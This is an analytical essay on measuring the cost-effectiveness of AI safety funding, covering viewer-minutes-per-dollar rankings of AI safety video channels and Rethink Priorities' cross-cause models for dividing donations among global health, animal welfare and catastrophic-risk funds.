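These two events are not equally valuable, so a funder can't rank the proposals by probability alone. The funder could use forecasts to estimate the probabilities and pairwise judgements to estimate the relative value of the events. If one event has a 40% chance and the other has a 10% chance but five times the value, the second proposal has a slightly higher expected value (0.5 against 0.4, with the first event's value set at 1).

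Comparisons among the nine grants also describe each grant only at its actual size, while a funder choosing the size needs something like the curves of value against funding that some evaluators draw. The comparisons cannot show whether any grant was worth making, since all the ratios would be the same if every grant were a thousand times less valuable. One way to find out whether a grant beats keeping the money is to add an amount of money to the list of items, as *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* did. One commenter summarised the respondents as roughly indifferent between a 5% improvement in US AI policy, $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 32.5 good explanatory videos and 13 technical AI academics. That would make a video worth about $250,000 and an academic about $620,000. The commenter found the result extremely implausible and thought the respondents greatly underrated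 the US government. Some of the disagreement may come from the question, since "5% better policy" could mean very different things to different respondents.

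## Viewer-minutes per dollar for AI safety videos

Videos leave a better public record than most AI safety work because YouTube counts their views. For this reason, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) started with videos in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They wanted to build a "GiveWell for AI safety", modelled on the evaluator that publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for global health charities. Both had some stake in the work they were ranking, because Austin Chen founded Manifund, which funds such videos, and Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants there. Chen introduced the ranking in Manifund's newsletter, where he wrote that videos were among its most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved.

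### Measured and judged factors

The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

viewer-minutes (quality-adjusted) = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*.

The first three factors give the time people spent watching, and the other three weight it. The score is the total divided by the channel's cost.

| Factor | Meaning | Normal range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views and length | – | – | YouTube's public data |
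| Share watched | how much of the video an average viewer sees | 0 to 100% | creators' statistics, or 33% if they sent none |
| Audience quality, *Qa* | value of reaching this viewer, compared with a random person in the world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 | judgement |
| Fidelity, *Qf* | value of a minute, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 | judgement |
| Alignment of message, *Qm* | how close the message is to the one the funder most wants to spread | −1 to 1 | judgement |
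| Cost | spending plus unpaid time, minus revenue | – | creators, grant records and estimates |

Within their normal ranges, audience quality and fidelity can together change a score by a factor of a million. Alignment can make the score negative if the video spreads the opposite of what the funder believes. Fidelity and alignment also overlap. Abramovitch and Chen define fidelity to include both the importance of the message and how clearly the video conveys it, so a funder who cares half as much about a message might halve both fidelity and alignment, cutting the score to a quarter.

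The weights they used vary much less than this. Every channel got at least 2 for audience quality, since anyone who watches such videos has internet access, free time and some interest in the subject. No channel except Robert Miles's got more than 0.5 for fidelity. One reader of the newsletter proposed Anthropic's videos as a more typical reference than Miles's. That would multiply every channel's fidelity by the same number, which would preserve the ranking but change any comparison with something outside the list. The spreadsheet is public, and Abramovitch encourages people to enter their own weights.

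### Robert Miles's channel, from views to score

Miles has made videos explaining AI safety for about ten years. Abramovitch collected the views and lengths with a script and assumed that people watched 33% of each video, which gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles had about $300,000 in recorded grants over three years, and Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years. That comes to $1 million, or 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. Multiplying by the channel's total quality weight of 12, which came entirely from audience quality, gives about 380 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

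Miles's weight of 12 came from an informal poll in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video creators they watched or liked. Four worked in AI safety, and the rest were mostly people at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a local social event. They all named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. The poll has the same weakness as Coefficient Giving's survey of career influences, because it sampled people near the field instead of Miles's viewers. Michaël Trazzi, who runs two of the ranked channels, added that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and so the most likely to come to mind. Abramovitch's better argument was that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, a computer science channel with a young, technical audience. If Miles had received the same weight as Rational Animations, 4, his score would be about 126.

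Miles then corrected the data. YouTube's statistics showed 46.4 million viewer-minutes for the channel. Miles's appearances on Computerphile added an estimated 97.3 million, or 74.8 million excluding the earliest ones, which no grant had funded. Miles also put total funding at about $300,000. The table shows how each correction changes the score, with the quality weight fixed at 12.

| Viewer-minutes counted | Score at a cost of $1 million | Score at a cost of $300,000 |
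|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million, as first estimated | 380 | 1,300 |
| 46.4 million, the channel's own statistics | 560 | 1,900 |
| 121 to 144 million, with Computerphile | 1,500 to 1,700 | 4,800 to 5,700 |

The change from 380 to 560 is hard to dispute because it only replaces an estimate with a count. The other changes depend on what the calculation should include. Neither column includes Computerphile's production costs. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up. Another commenter noted that some of the grant money paid for other projects, which would make the videos cheaper still.

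### Three ways to buy attention

Abramovitch and Chen conclude that a good channel produces 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and compare this with three ways of buying attention directly.

| Benchmark | Assumptions | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people to watch | world average income of $12,000 a year, or $6 an hour | 10 |
| Promote a video on YouTube | 3 cents for a view of 15 seconds | 8 |
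| Super Bowl advertisement | $8 million for 30 seconds, 120 million viewers | 7.5 |

The arithmetic is right, apart from some rounding, but the first two benchmarks are in raw minutes and the headline figure is weighted. Miles's channel gets 380 weighted minutes per dollar but 32 raw minutes, and the raw figure is three or four times the benchmarks. Mox has advertised a fellowship for video creators based on the analysis. It uses a raw figure of about 120 minutes per dollar across AI safety videos, which is 12 to 15 times the benchmarks.

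Weighting both sides is harder. Abramovitch and Chen multiply the Super Bowl figure by 3 because its audience is mainly American, which gives 24. Elsewhere, Abramovitch suggests income as a rough guide to audience quality, which would give the average American a weight of about 7 and the Super Bowl a score of just over 50. That is still well below 150, and adjusting for fidelity would probably lower the score of a 30-second advertisement further. Weighting by income doesn't change the figure for paying people to watch, because someone who counts seven times as much also costs seven times as much to hire. The benchmarks leave out the cost of making the video, so they overstate viewer-minutes per dollar. The channels therefore probably do have an advantage over advertising, but one closer to tenfold than the thirtyfold that comes from comparing 300 with 10.

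Advertising can also inflate a channel's score. Trazzi pointed out that some podcasts pay to promote their episodes. If the evaluators have no watch-time data for an hour-long podcast, they count every view as 20 minutes. At 3 cents a view, promotion then appears to buy 667 minutes per dollar. If the people who see the promotion leave after 15 seconds, it buys only about 8. Abramovitch replied that promotion is a legitimate expense and already counts as a cost, but this answers the objection only for channels that supplied their actual watch time.

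### A score of 18 or 389

The longest dispute concerned Trazzi's TikTok channel, which mostly carries short clips from interviews about AI. Trazzi said that the evaluators had scored it at 18, but that correct data gave a score of 389, about 22 times as high.

The figures of 18 and 389 only make sense as raw viewer-minutes per dollar, although Trazzi called both quality-adjusted. At Trazzi's cost of $8,000, 389 viewer-minutes per dollar implies 3.1 million minutes. With the evaluators' quality weight of 0.1, the same score would require 31 million minutes, but Trazzi later counted only 4.15 million for the channel's first three months. The gap between the two figures is therefore a factor of about 7 in watch time multiplied by a factor of 3 in cost. The disagreement about quality is a further factor of 10.

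The watch-time figure was a data error. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes, received views, and multiplied them by the average clip length and an assumed share watched. This gave about 5 seconds per view, while Trazzi's later count implies about 48. According to Trazzi, the average over all clips was misleading because clips of one to four minutes got most of the watch time and very short ones got few views. Trazzi complained that the request had come on the day of publication and that the evaluators had turned down an offer of help. Chen answered that waiting for everybody's feedback would delay the work too much, since the two evaluators together had about a quarter of a full-time worker's hours for it.

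Trazzi counted the cost as four weeks of a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all the weeks since the first clip and said the published figure of $24,000 should have been $26,000. Trazzi accepted $26,000 for the sake of argument and got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

| Version | Raw minutes per dollar | With the evaluators' weight (0.1) | With Trazzi's weight (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
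| As published | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Watch time corrected, all weeks at $2,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |
| Trazzi's first correction, four weeks at $2,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |

The middle row is the most defensible. The last row is right only if the 3.1 million minutes came from work done in the same four weeks.

The choice of column is a matter of judgement. The evaluators gave the channel 2 for audience quality and 0.1 for fidelity. Trazzi gave it 3 and 0.45, plus 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1.0. Most of the difference is in fidelity. Abramovitch thought that clips from other people's podcasts convey a message poorly, and another commenter doubted that idle TikTok scrollers absorb much. Trazzi replied that the most-watched clips were long enough to contain an argument, and that 15.5% of viewers had finished the most popular one. Trazzi had first put fidelity at 0.9, then halved it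 on noticing that a full podcast, Cognitive Revolution, had only 0.5 on the evaluators' scale. Even with the correct data, the channel either falls far short of the 150 to 300 range or just reaches it, depending on the column.

### Unpaid time as a cost

Abramovitch valued unpaid work at the rate each creator suggested, and defended this on two grounds. Creators could be doing something else with the time, and few will work unpaid forever. If unpaid time were free, a creator could also raise a channel's score by not drawing a salary. The rule affected several channels:

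- AI Species, run by Drew Spartz, spent $100,000 on its videos, and a year of Spartz's time added another $100,000.
- Miles's estimated cost rose from $300,000 to $1 million.
- Trazzi's rose from $8,000 to $26,000.

Counting unpaid time therefore reduced these three scores by a factor of 2 to 3.3. Abramovitch's rule is the right one for a funder deciding whether to pay somebody from now on, because the funder will be buying the time at roughly the stated rate. It also treats creators' time like the rooms and staff a university lends to a training programme. The rate is still a judgement. The ranking put the cost of AI in Context's video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, at $126,000. In a retrospective on its video programme, 80,000 Hours (2025), the career-advice non-profit that AI in Context belongs to, put the cost at about $160,000. The direct costs were the same, so the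 difference is in the price put on staff time.

Revenue causes a bigger problem. Abramovitch and Chen subtract income from advertisements and sponsors from a channel's costs, because the channel earned it without donations. For two years of Cognitive Revolution, they subtracted revenue of $500,000 from costs of $750,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If the podcast had earned $700,000 from the same audience, its net cost would have been $50,000 and its score five times as high. If it had earned $750,000, its score would have been infinite. Abramovitch concedes that such a channel "somewhat breaks" the formulas. The two top-ranked channels, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, both earn money from their videos. Starting a profitable channel may have been an excellent decision, but the channel would probably continue without a grant, so a high score is no reason to give it one.

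### Views instead of minutes

The ranking counts an hour of one person's attention the same as a minute from each of sixty people. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million. This implies an hour is worth about 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, compared with 30 times if value is proportional to time. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested that the value of a view might grow with the logarithm of the minutes. If it is proportional to log(1 + minutes), an hour is worth only 3.7 times as much as two minutes, and 27 million people would have to watch for an hour to match 100 million watching for two minutes.

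Advertising prices are some evidence of how the value of a view changes with a video's length. Spartz earned about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one, so a video four times as long earned 1.75 times as much per view. This partly reflects how many advertisements YouTube inserts. Spartz also said that a view of a very short video earns between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a view of a long one, and that creators of short videos find it hard to get their audience to do anything.

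Dickens recalculated the ranking using views per dollar and a combined index. The index is the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, each divided by its average across channels. Neither measure includes the quality weights.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined index |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
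| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Data errors affect these rankings too. With the corrected watch time and a cost of $26,000, the TikTok channel's combined index rises to about 2.4, which moves it from fifth place to first. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 35 views per dollar comes from dividing 17 million views of its whole channel by the podcast's estimated cost of $500,000. Trazzi counted only about 1 million views for the podcast, which gives 2 views per dollar and puts it in ninth place. Abramovitch agreed that this entry was very uncertain.

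Some channels' rankings hardly depend on the scoring rule. Rational Animations came eighth on both raw and adjusted minutes and ninth on Dickens's measures, because it had spent $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. AI in Context and AI Species do well on all of these measures. But the evaluators' remark that short videos are less cost-effective follows largely from counting minutes and giving TikTok low weights, as one commenter said at the time. Abramovitch replied that the claim favouring 5- to 30-minute videos was meant to be very weak, since the sample was small.

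### Watching and acting

Several readers objected that views are not the end goal of funding AI safety videos. One compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about cases of malaria prevented. Another, Lucia, listed the steps from money to a video, views, changed beliefs, changed behaviour and finally lower risk. Lucia suggested measuring the later steps with surveys, shares and clicks on links to career advice.

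The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, already surveys readers. Its founder reported that 22% of people came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching its material and kept that view. The founder also estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar, assuming that a reader spends 57 seconds on a short article and 123 on a long one. Together, these figures imply a cost of two to four cents to change somebody's mind. The real cost is probably higher, because the number of readers comes mostly from circulation figures, which the founder thinks may be too high. The survey is more useful than the reading-time estimate, and a video channel could run a similar one.

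Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting the actions viewers take. The main example is Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel that was not in the original ranking. It devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives about AI risk. The video led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI, which provided the email tool, had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations. If it led to fewer than 2,000, its rate was below 0.15%.

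Trazzi's full formula replaces minutes with actions and adds two weights:

value = views × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm* × actions per view × *Qn* × *Qo*.

*Qn* is higher for scarce types of video, and *Qo* is higher for original work. Trazzi's example of originality is *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd that had about 500,000 views and probably cost less than $20,000. A drawback of adding these weights is that the formula now has five weights set by judgement instead of three. It also counts fidelity twice, because a clearer video should already produce more actions per view.

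Counting actions also favours videos that ask for something easy. Trazzi admits that the measure may be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Trazzi suggests comparing channels only within a category, such as podcasts, technical explainers or short clips, and asking which category is limiting how many people enter the field. Comparisons within a category are easier to defend, but a funder still has to divide the money between categories.

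### The next video

Abramovitch and Chen say they measured average cost-effectiveness, although a funder would want the marginal figure. Later figures for the channel AI in Context allow a rough test of the difference. When they ranked the channel, it had one major video, with about 4.5 million views. By December 2025, that video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours watched, at $0.11 per hour. The second, about the Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode, had 2.7 million views at $0.39 per hour. In the ranking's units, the first produced roughly 550 raw viewer-minutes per dollar and the second about 150.

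A prediction for the second video based on the first would have been about 3.5 times too high. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours had warned of this in September, and Dickens had suggested a Bayesian adjustment that would pull channels with few videos towards the average. The second video still did as well as many established channels, and had been out for three months less. The evaluators left out future growth because every creator would argue that their own channel was going to grow. The host of Doom Debates objected that this penalises young channels, whose value lies mostly in the chance that they become large. Views of the *AI 2027* video doubled, which supports part of this objection by showing that a snapshot undercounts recent work.

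The average applies even less to a programme for new creators. Mox planned to pay twenty fellows for three months and advertised a figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure comes from channels that survived long enough to be ranked, and one commenter asked for failed attempts to be counted too. If half the fellows never find an audience, the other half must average 240 minutes per dollar for the programme to match the advertised figure.

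### Towards comparing videos with other work

Abramovitch planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare communication with training programmes, research and policy work. In April 2026, replying to a question below Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Chen said that Manifund was not preparing any more analyses of this kind. Chen had given some reasons in the same thread the previous September: few people are good at such work, publishing criticism in a close-knit field takes a thick skin, and large funders gain little by making their own estimates public. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that estimates go out of date quickly, because a line of research can lose favour within a few years and an election can change the value of a policy group overnight.

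80,000 Hours has come closest to comparing videos with something else. In its retrospective, it guesses that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers pay less attention and are less likely to be the people it wants to reach. At the low end of that range, the two videos cost $33 and $117 per equivalent hour of reading, which 80,000 Hours still considers towards the cheaper end of its worthwhile programmes. A reader of 80,000 Hours's review of 2023 to mid-2025 calculated that the organisation as a whole spent $18 per hour of engagement in 2024. To match that average, an hour of the first video has to be worth at least 1/164 of an average hour of engagement, and an hour of the second at least 1/46. Both thresholds fall within the guessed range, so the comparison does not show whether the videos were the better use of money. Messinger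 said that the team had no final measure of impact yet and called this its biggest open question.

Manifund's other attempts at evaluation do not use a common unit. *GiveWell for AI safety*, written after about 20 hours' thought, discusses how to choose organisations by their theory of change. *Announcing Manival* describes a tool in which language models search the web, score a proposal on qualities such as its leaders' expertise, and combine the scores into an overall evaluation. Chen now also advises grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects seeking money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes it as a cross between a company directory and GiveWell, and announces a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Funders will see which projects experienced reviewers recommend and why, but the plan includes no estimate of benefit per dollar.

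FutureSearch's forecasting question, about costly public action by outsiders, can cover more kinds of work. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* argues that this question suits the large majority of AI safety proposals, while accepting that uptake is not the same as impact. The question is less suitable for a video that asks people to email their representatives, since thousands of viewers may act without any of them taking a costly step that appears in public records.

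## Comparing AI safety funds with other causes

Donors can use viewer-minutes to rank video channels, but they need another method to compare those channels with malaria nets or better conditions for hens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism community, has built two models for comparing causes. The first, from 2023, simulates single projects. The second, from 2026, divides a budget among eight funds, one of which makes AI safety grants. Both models allow for the possibility that a project raises the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

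### Success, no effect or harm

The 2023 model measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) averted per $1,000. For global health, Rethink Priorities borrowed estimates from GiveWell and others, based largely on randomised trials and health statistics. The original estimates didn't include uncertainty, so the team added a probability distribution to each.

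Nobody has trial results for projects against existential risk, so the model simulates what might happen:

1. It draws at random whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires.
2. It draws the size of the effect, which is a proportional change in the yearly risk. The change lasts a few decades at most.
3. It draws whether a catastrophe happens, with and without the project.
4. If the project made a difference, it counts the years of human life gained or lost. By default it stops counting after 1,000 years and keeps the population within the Earth's capacity.

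The program runs the simulation 150,000 times. In most runs the project changes nothing, because either no catastrophe would have happened without it or one happens anyway. Multiplying the benefit by the chance of success would give the same mean with much less computing, but the simulation also shows how often the money is wasted or does harm, which matters to a donor who dislikes those outcomes.

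The model came with two AI projects as templates. The "AI Misalignment Megaproject" costs $8 billion to $20 billion and has a 3% chance of success. A reply in the comments below Rethink Priorities' description of the model put the project's reduction in existential risk at about 0.6% over the next century, once other factors are included. If that means percentage points, the reduction is 60 basis points, and each basis point costs $130 million to $330 million. This is within the range of the field-level estimates for a field that spends $1 billion a year. The other template, a small-scale project, lowers the risk by 1 to 55 in a million.

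One commenter thought both projects should achieve more, and that $8 billion should buy better than a 3% chance. Rethink Priorities replied that money alone may not help much. If alignment is very hard, no amount of money will be enough, and if it is easy, someone will solve it without the extra money. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, AI companies still have to adopt the solution. Another commenter asked why the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small one. They expected a large project to be less likely to have no effect, and more likely to succeed or backfire. Rethink Priorities agreed.

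Staff had meant to supply authoritative default inputs but could not agree on them, and they told readers to put "very little trust" in the numbers. One reason for caution is that the defaults made a project against natural disasters about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. Much of that project's value over a 1,000-year horizon came from smaller disasters that kill many people without causing extinction.

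### The inputs that drive the 2023 results

If the user extends the horizon far enough, people leave the solar system and spread at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume, and with it the population, then grows with the cube of time. If *v* is the speed of expansion and *T* is the time until extinction, total life-years are roughly proportional to

*v*³ × *T*⁴.

In Rethink Priorities' model, doubling the speed multiplies the value of the future by 8, doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16, and doubling the value of each life doubles it. Rethink Priorities found that speed and time mattered more than anything else in the model, and called both radically uncertain. Work on existential risk had by far the highest expected value over the long term, and most of that value came from extreme draws of a few such inputs.

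These extremes also make the average unstable. A project that lowers the risk by 1 to 55 in a million prevents a net total of between zero and eight catastrophes in 150,000 runs, and a single run in which it backfires and destroys an enormous future can outweigh them all. With a long horizon, the estimated mean changed sign from one batch of runs to the next and settled only after billions of draws.

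The model draws each input independently, and if the inputs are in fact related, more draws would not fix the error. If projects are most likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread fastest, the harm falls on the most valuable futures, and Rethink Priorities says the expected value could become "massively negative". That would be a larger effect than in the invented training grant, which lost a third of its value when two of its inputs were correlated.

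### The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds in proportions set by a new model. Two of the eight work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund) and three on animal welfare. The other three work on global catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio on biosecurity, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund on AI safety, and another Longview fund on nuclear weapons.

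For each fund, staff simulate what an extra $1 million achieves in units that suit its work, such as years of human life or years of suffering averted for hens. They sort the effects into six periods: 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and more than 500 years from now. They then summarise the simulations in eight ways, one for each attitude to risk, which gives a grid of 48 numbers for each kind of effect. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the attitudes:

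- Neutral: the ordinary mean.
- Upside-sceptical: the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes count for less and less, and those above the 99.9th percentile count for nothing.
- Downside-critical: harms count five times.
- Weighted linear utility, in several strengths: the larger a benefit, the less each unit of it counts, and the larger a harm, the more each unit counts.
- Combined: upside-sceptical and downside-critical together.

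The next step applies a worldview, which is a set of answers to the questions that data can't settle. A worldview has a moral weight for each kind of effect, a weight from 0 to 1 for each time period, and one of the attitudes to risk. It also has a discount on every fund outside AI safety, for the chance that AI makes that fund's work irrelevant. Before the discount, a fund's score is

score = sum over effects of [moral weight × sum over periods of (effect in that period × weight of that period)].

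Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life per $1 million in the first period, 910, 325 and 65 in the next three, and none after 100 years. With weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 for those four periods, the sum is about 12,900. Including reduced disability and higher incomes raises GiveWell's total to about 20,000.

Finally, the model allocates the budget $2 million at a time. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, using a separate diminishing-returns curve for each fund. The Cross-Cause Fund uses 14 worldviews, each with a credence (a subjective probability that it is right). At launch, the model used nine methods for settling disagreements between the worldviews, and the final split was a weighted average of their results.

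The May 2026 split assumed a budget of $200 million and gave 46% ($92 million) to animal welfare, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Global health and catastrophic risks shared the other $108 million. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page says the division among the three catastrophic-risk funds is less reliable than the rest, because it depends on how much of the total risk comes from each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

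The recommended split depends on the assumed budget. In one worked example with a single worldview, all of a $10 million budget goes to Sentinel Bio, while a $100 million budget is split 60 to 40 between Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund. Rethink Priorities' *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that the Cross-Cause Fund's first payment was just over $700,000, much less than $200 million. The team divided it in the proportions the model recommended, which makes sense if each gift is part of a much larger sum that donors will eventually give. If little more money arrives, the first $700,000 should have gone to whichever funds the model ranks highest for the first dollar.

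### The Frontier AI Fund's score

The walkthrough uses a dataset from March 2026 and includes enough numbers to follow the AI fund through the model. The example worldview gives moral weight only to humans, weights effects after 500 years at 0.1 and applies no AI discount. The table shows the scores per $1 million under two attitudes to risk.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
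| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

With the neutral attitude, the AI fund scores about 10²⁶ times as high as GiveWell but a tenth as high as Sentinel Bio. It would receive nothing until diminishing returns had cut the marginal value of the biosecurity and nuclear funds by about 90% each. With the upside-sceptical attitude, its score is by far the lowest. The AI fund receives no money in any of the walkthrough's examples.

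The two columns also show how much harm the model attributes to the AI fund. The sceptical rule discounts only the best 2.5% of outcomes, yet this moves the score from slightly positive to very negative. This implies that the discounted benefits are worth about 2.8 × 10³¹ and everything else adds up to about −2.7 × 10³¹. The difference is so small that if the benefits were 5% smaller, even a risk-neutral donor should refuse to give. The same calculation for Sentinel Bio gives about 1.2 × 10³¹ of benefits and very little harm. The AI fund's benefits are more than twice as large, so it ranks lower only because of the harm in the simulations.

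The estimate of harm therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the estimate of benefit. There is some case for including harm, since a commenter on an earlier calculator argued that past safety research had sped up AI development. But no one has measured the harm to within 5%, and the fact that benefit and harm nearly cancel may also be partly due to sampling error, as it was in 2023.

According to the walkthrough, the scores are negative because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. A simpler explanation is that the sceptical rule discounts unlikely good outcomes but not unlikely bad ones. For example, a project with a 1% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 0.5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise no effect has a mean of +0.5. The rule removes nearly all of the good and none of the harm, so the score becomes about −0.5, even though the most likely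 outcome is still no effect.

### Who supplied the inputs

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* and its other documents describe a mixture of data, expert opinion and staff judgement.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| What each fund will support | information from the funds, including past grants |
| Benefit per dollar | the funds' data where available, otherwise staff estimates based on research and experts' views |
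| Diminishing returns | staff, outside experts and fund managers |
| Shares of extinction risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | staff guesses, after consulting experts they know |
| Discount on funds outside AI safety | 40%, a staff judgement after informal conversations |
| Moral weights, time weights, attitudes to risk and credences | staff, drawing on research and expert consultation |

The discount has the best-documented origin of the inputs. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities settled on 40% after asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. Davis called this an approximation without a rigorous model behind it, and suggested replacing it with a formal survey or a Delphi panel, a structured method that health economists use.

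Estimates depend on judgement even when someone has counted the results. To estimate how many hens an animal charity's campaigns help per dollar, staff combined an outside evaluator's figure of 11 with the charity's own count of 2. They first multiplied the charity's count by 6 to 15, because campaigns make reforms happen sooner, and then cut the result by 70%, because the next dollar probably helps fewer hens than past dollars did. The combined estimate was 10. When a reader pointed out that marginal cost-effectiveness matters, not the average, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities agreed, and said that the best estimates the team could find were averages over past spending. Staff did not reduce the outside evaluator's figure, although it was also an average.

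For the AI fund, the equivalent of "hens per dollar" is a change in the probability of extinction, which nobody can count. Outsiders also have little chance to check what the fund supports, because Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds to donors but not to the public, which lets it support confidential projects. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview, but says it analyses every fund independently and has no role in the funds' grant decisions.

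### Effects more than 500 years away

Soon after the launch, a reader named Clara asked whether the results depended heavily on giving the last time period a weight of zero or some other number. Rethink Priorities confirmed that they can. The AI fund's score implies about 1.1 × 10³¹ years of life per $1 million in that period, so even a weight of 10⁻²⁶ would leave the fund with 110,000 points, more than five times GiveWell's total. In a risk-neutral worldview, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore changes little, but lowering it to zero removes almost the whole case for the fund.

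Rethink Priorities gave two reasons why the final split is less fragile than this. First, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away, on the grounds that we are clueless about such effects. Second, caring about the far future does not always favour these funds. A very risk-averse donor who gives the last period a weight of 1% might avoid some of them, because permanent harm to the future would be so large.

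How much protection the first reason offers depends on the method for combining worldviews. The walkthrough gives 80% credence to an upside-sceptical worldview and 20% to a risk-neutral one, with $10 million to spend. If the money is divided between the worldviews in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the model averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000. Other methods resemble negotiations between the worldviews over the split. Rethink Priorities recommends putting no more than half the weight on any single method. This limits the damage from a bad method, but makes part of the split depend on how much staff trust each one.

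The far-future numbers rest on the "time of perils" hypothesis that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall to a much lower level if humanity survives. If the risk instead stays at 1% per century, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries, which is 10¹⁴ years of life with 10 billion people alive at a time. At the megaproject's price per basis point, $1 million would then save 30 to 75 million expected years of life. That is still 1,500 to 3,750 times GiveWell's score, but far less than 10²⁶ times. Duffy acknowledged that leaving out other paths for the risk is a weakness. The team adopted the hypothesis partly because it made the calculation tractable and partly because it is common among people who work on these risks.

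Another reader, Vasco Grilo, thought it inconsistent to model effects 500 years away while leaving out the effects of farming reforms on soil animals because they are too uncertain. Duffy replied that researchers have frameworks for extinction risk and at least agree that preventing extinction is good, while even the direction of the effect on soil animals is unknown. This distinction is fair for the value of survival but weaker for the AI fund, because the model's figures leave the direction of that fund's effect in doubt.

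Rethink Priorities told Clara that it would soon release a more detailed sensitivity analysis, and its *Frequently asked questions* describes the analysis as in preparation. Davis reported that, in one test, raising the AI discount from 40% to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety and reduced the total for catastrophic risks. This may be because, in the walkthrough, Sentinel Bio's neutral score is 1.12 × 10³⁰ even after a 90% cut, still slightly above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. Discounting other funds also can't help the AI fund in a worldview where its own score is negative.

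Rethink Priorities has since revised the model. Each fund now has its own multiplier, which can be above 1, for the effects of AI. Each worldview has separate factors for effects that fade and for effects whose direction is unknowable, so a donor can now doubt that a project's effects will last without saying that future people matter less. Six methods of combining worldviews have replaced the original nine.

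### Whether only extinction lasts

GiveWell's score excludes everything after the first 100 years, although the children its grants save may have children of their own. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that, in standard population models, other interventions have lasting benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. This challenges the usual argument for putting extinction first, which is that its effects are permanent while those of other good works fade.

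The simplest version of the argument assumes only that the population grows in proportion to its size and never reaches a ceiling. Let *V* be the total value of the future. Lowering the probability of extinction by a fraction ε gains ε*V*. Raising today's population by the same fraction makes every later generation larger by that fraction, so it also gains ε*V*. The size of the future therefore cancels when the two gains are compared, which removes the factor of 10²⁶.

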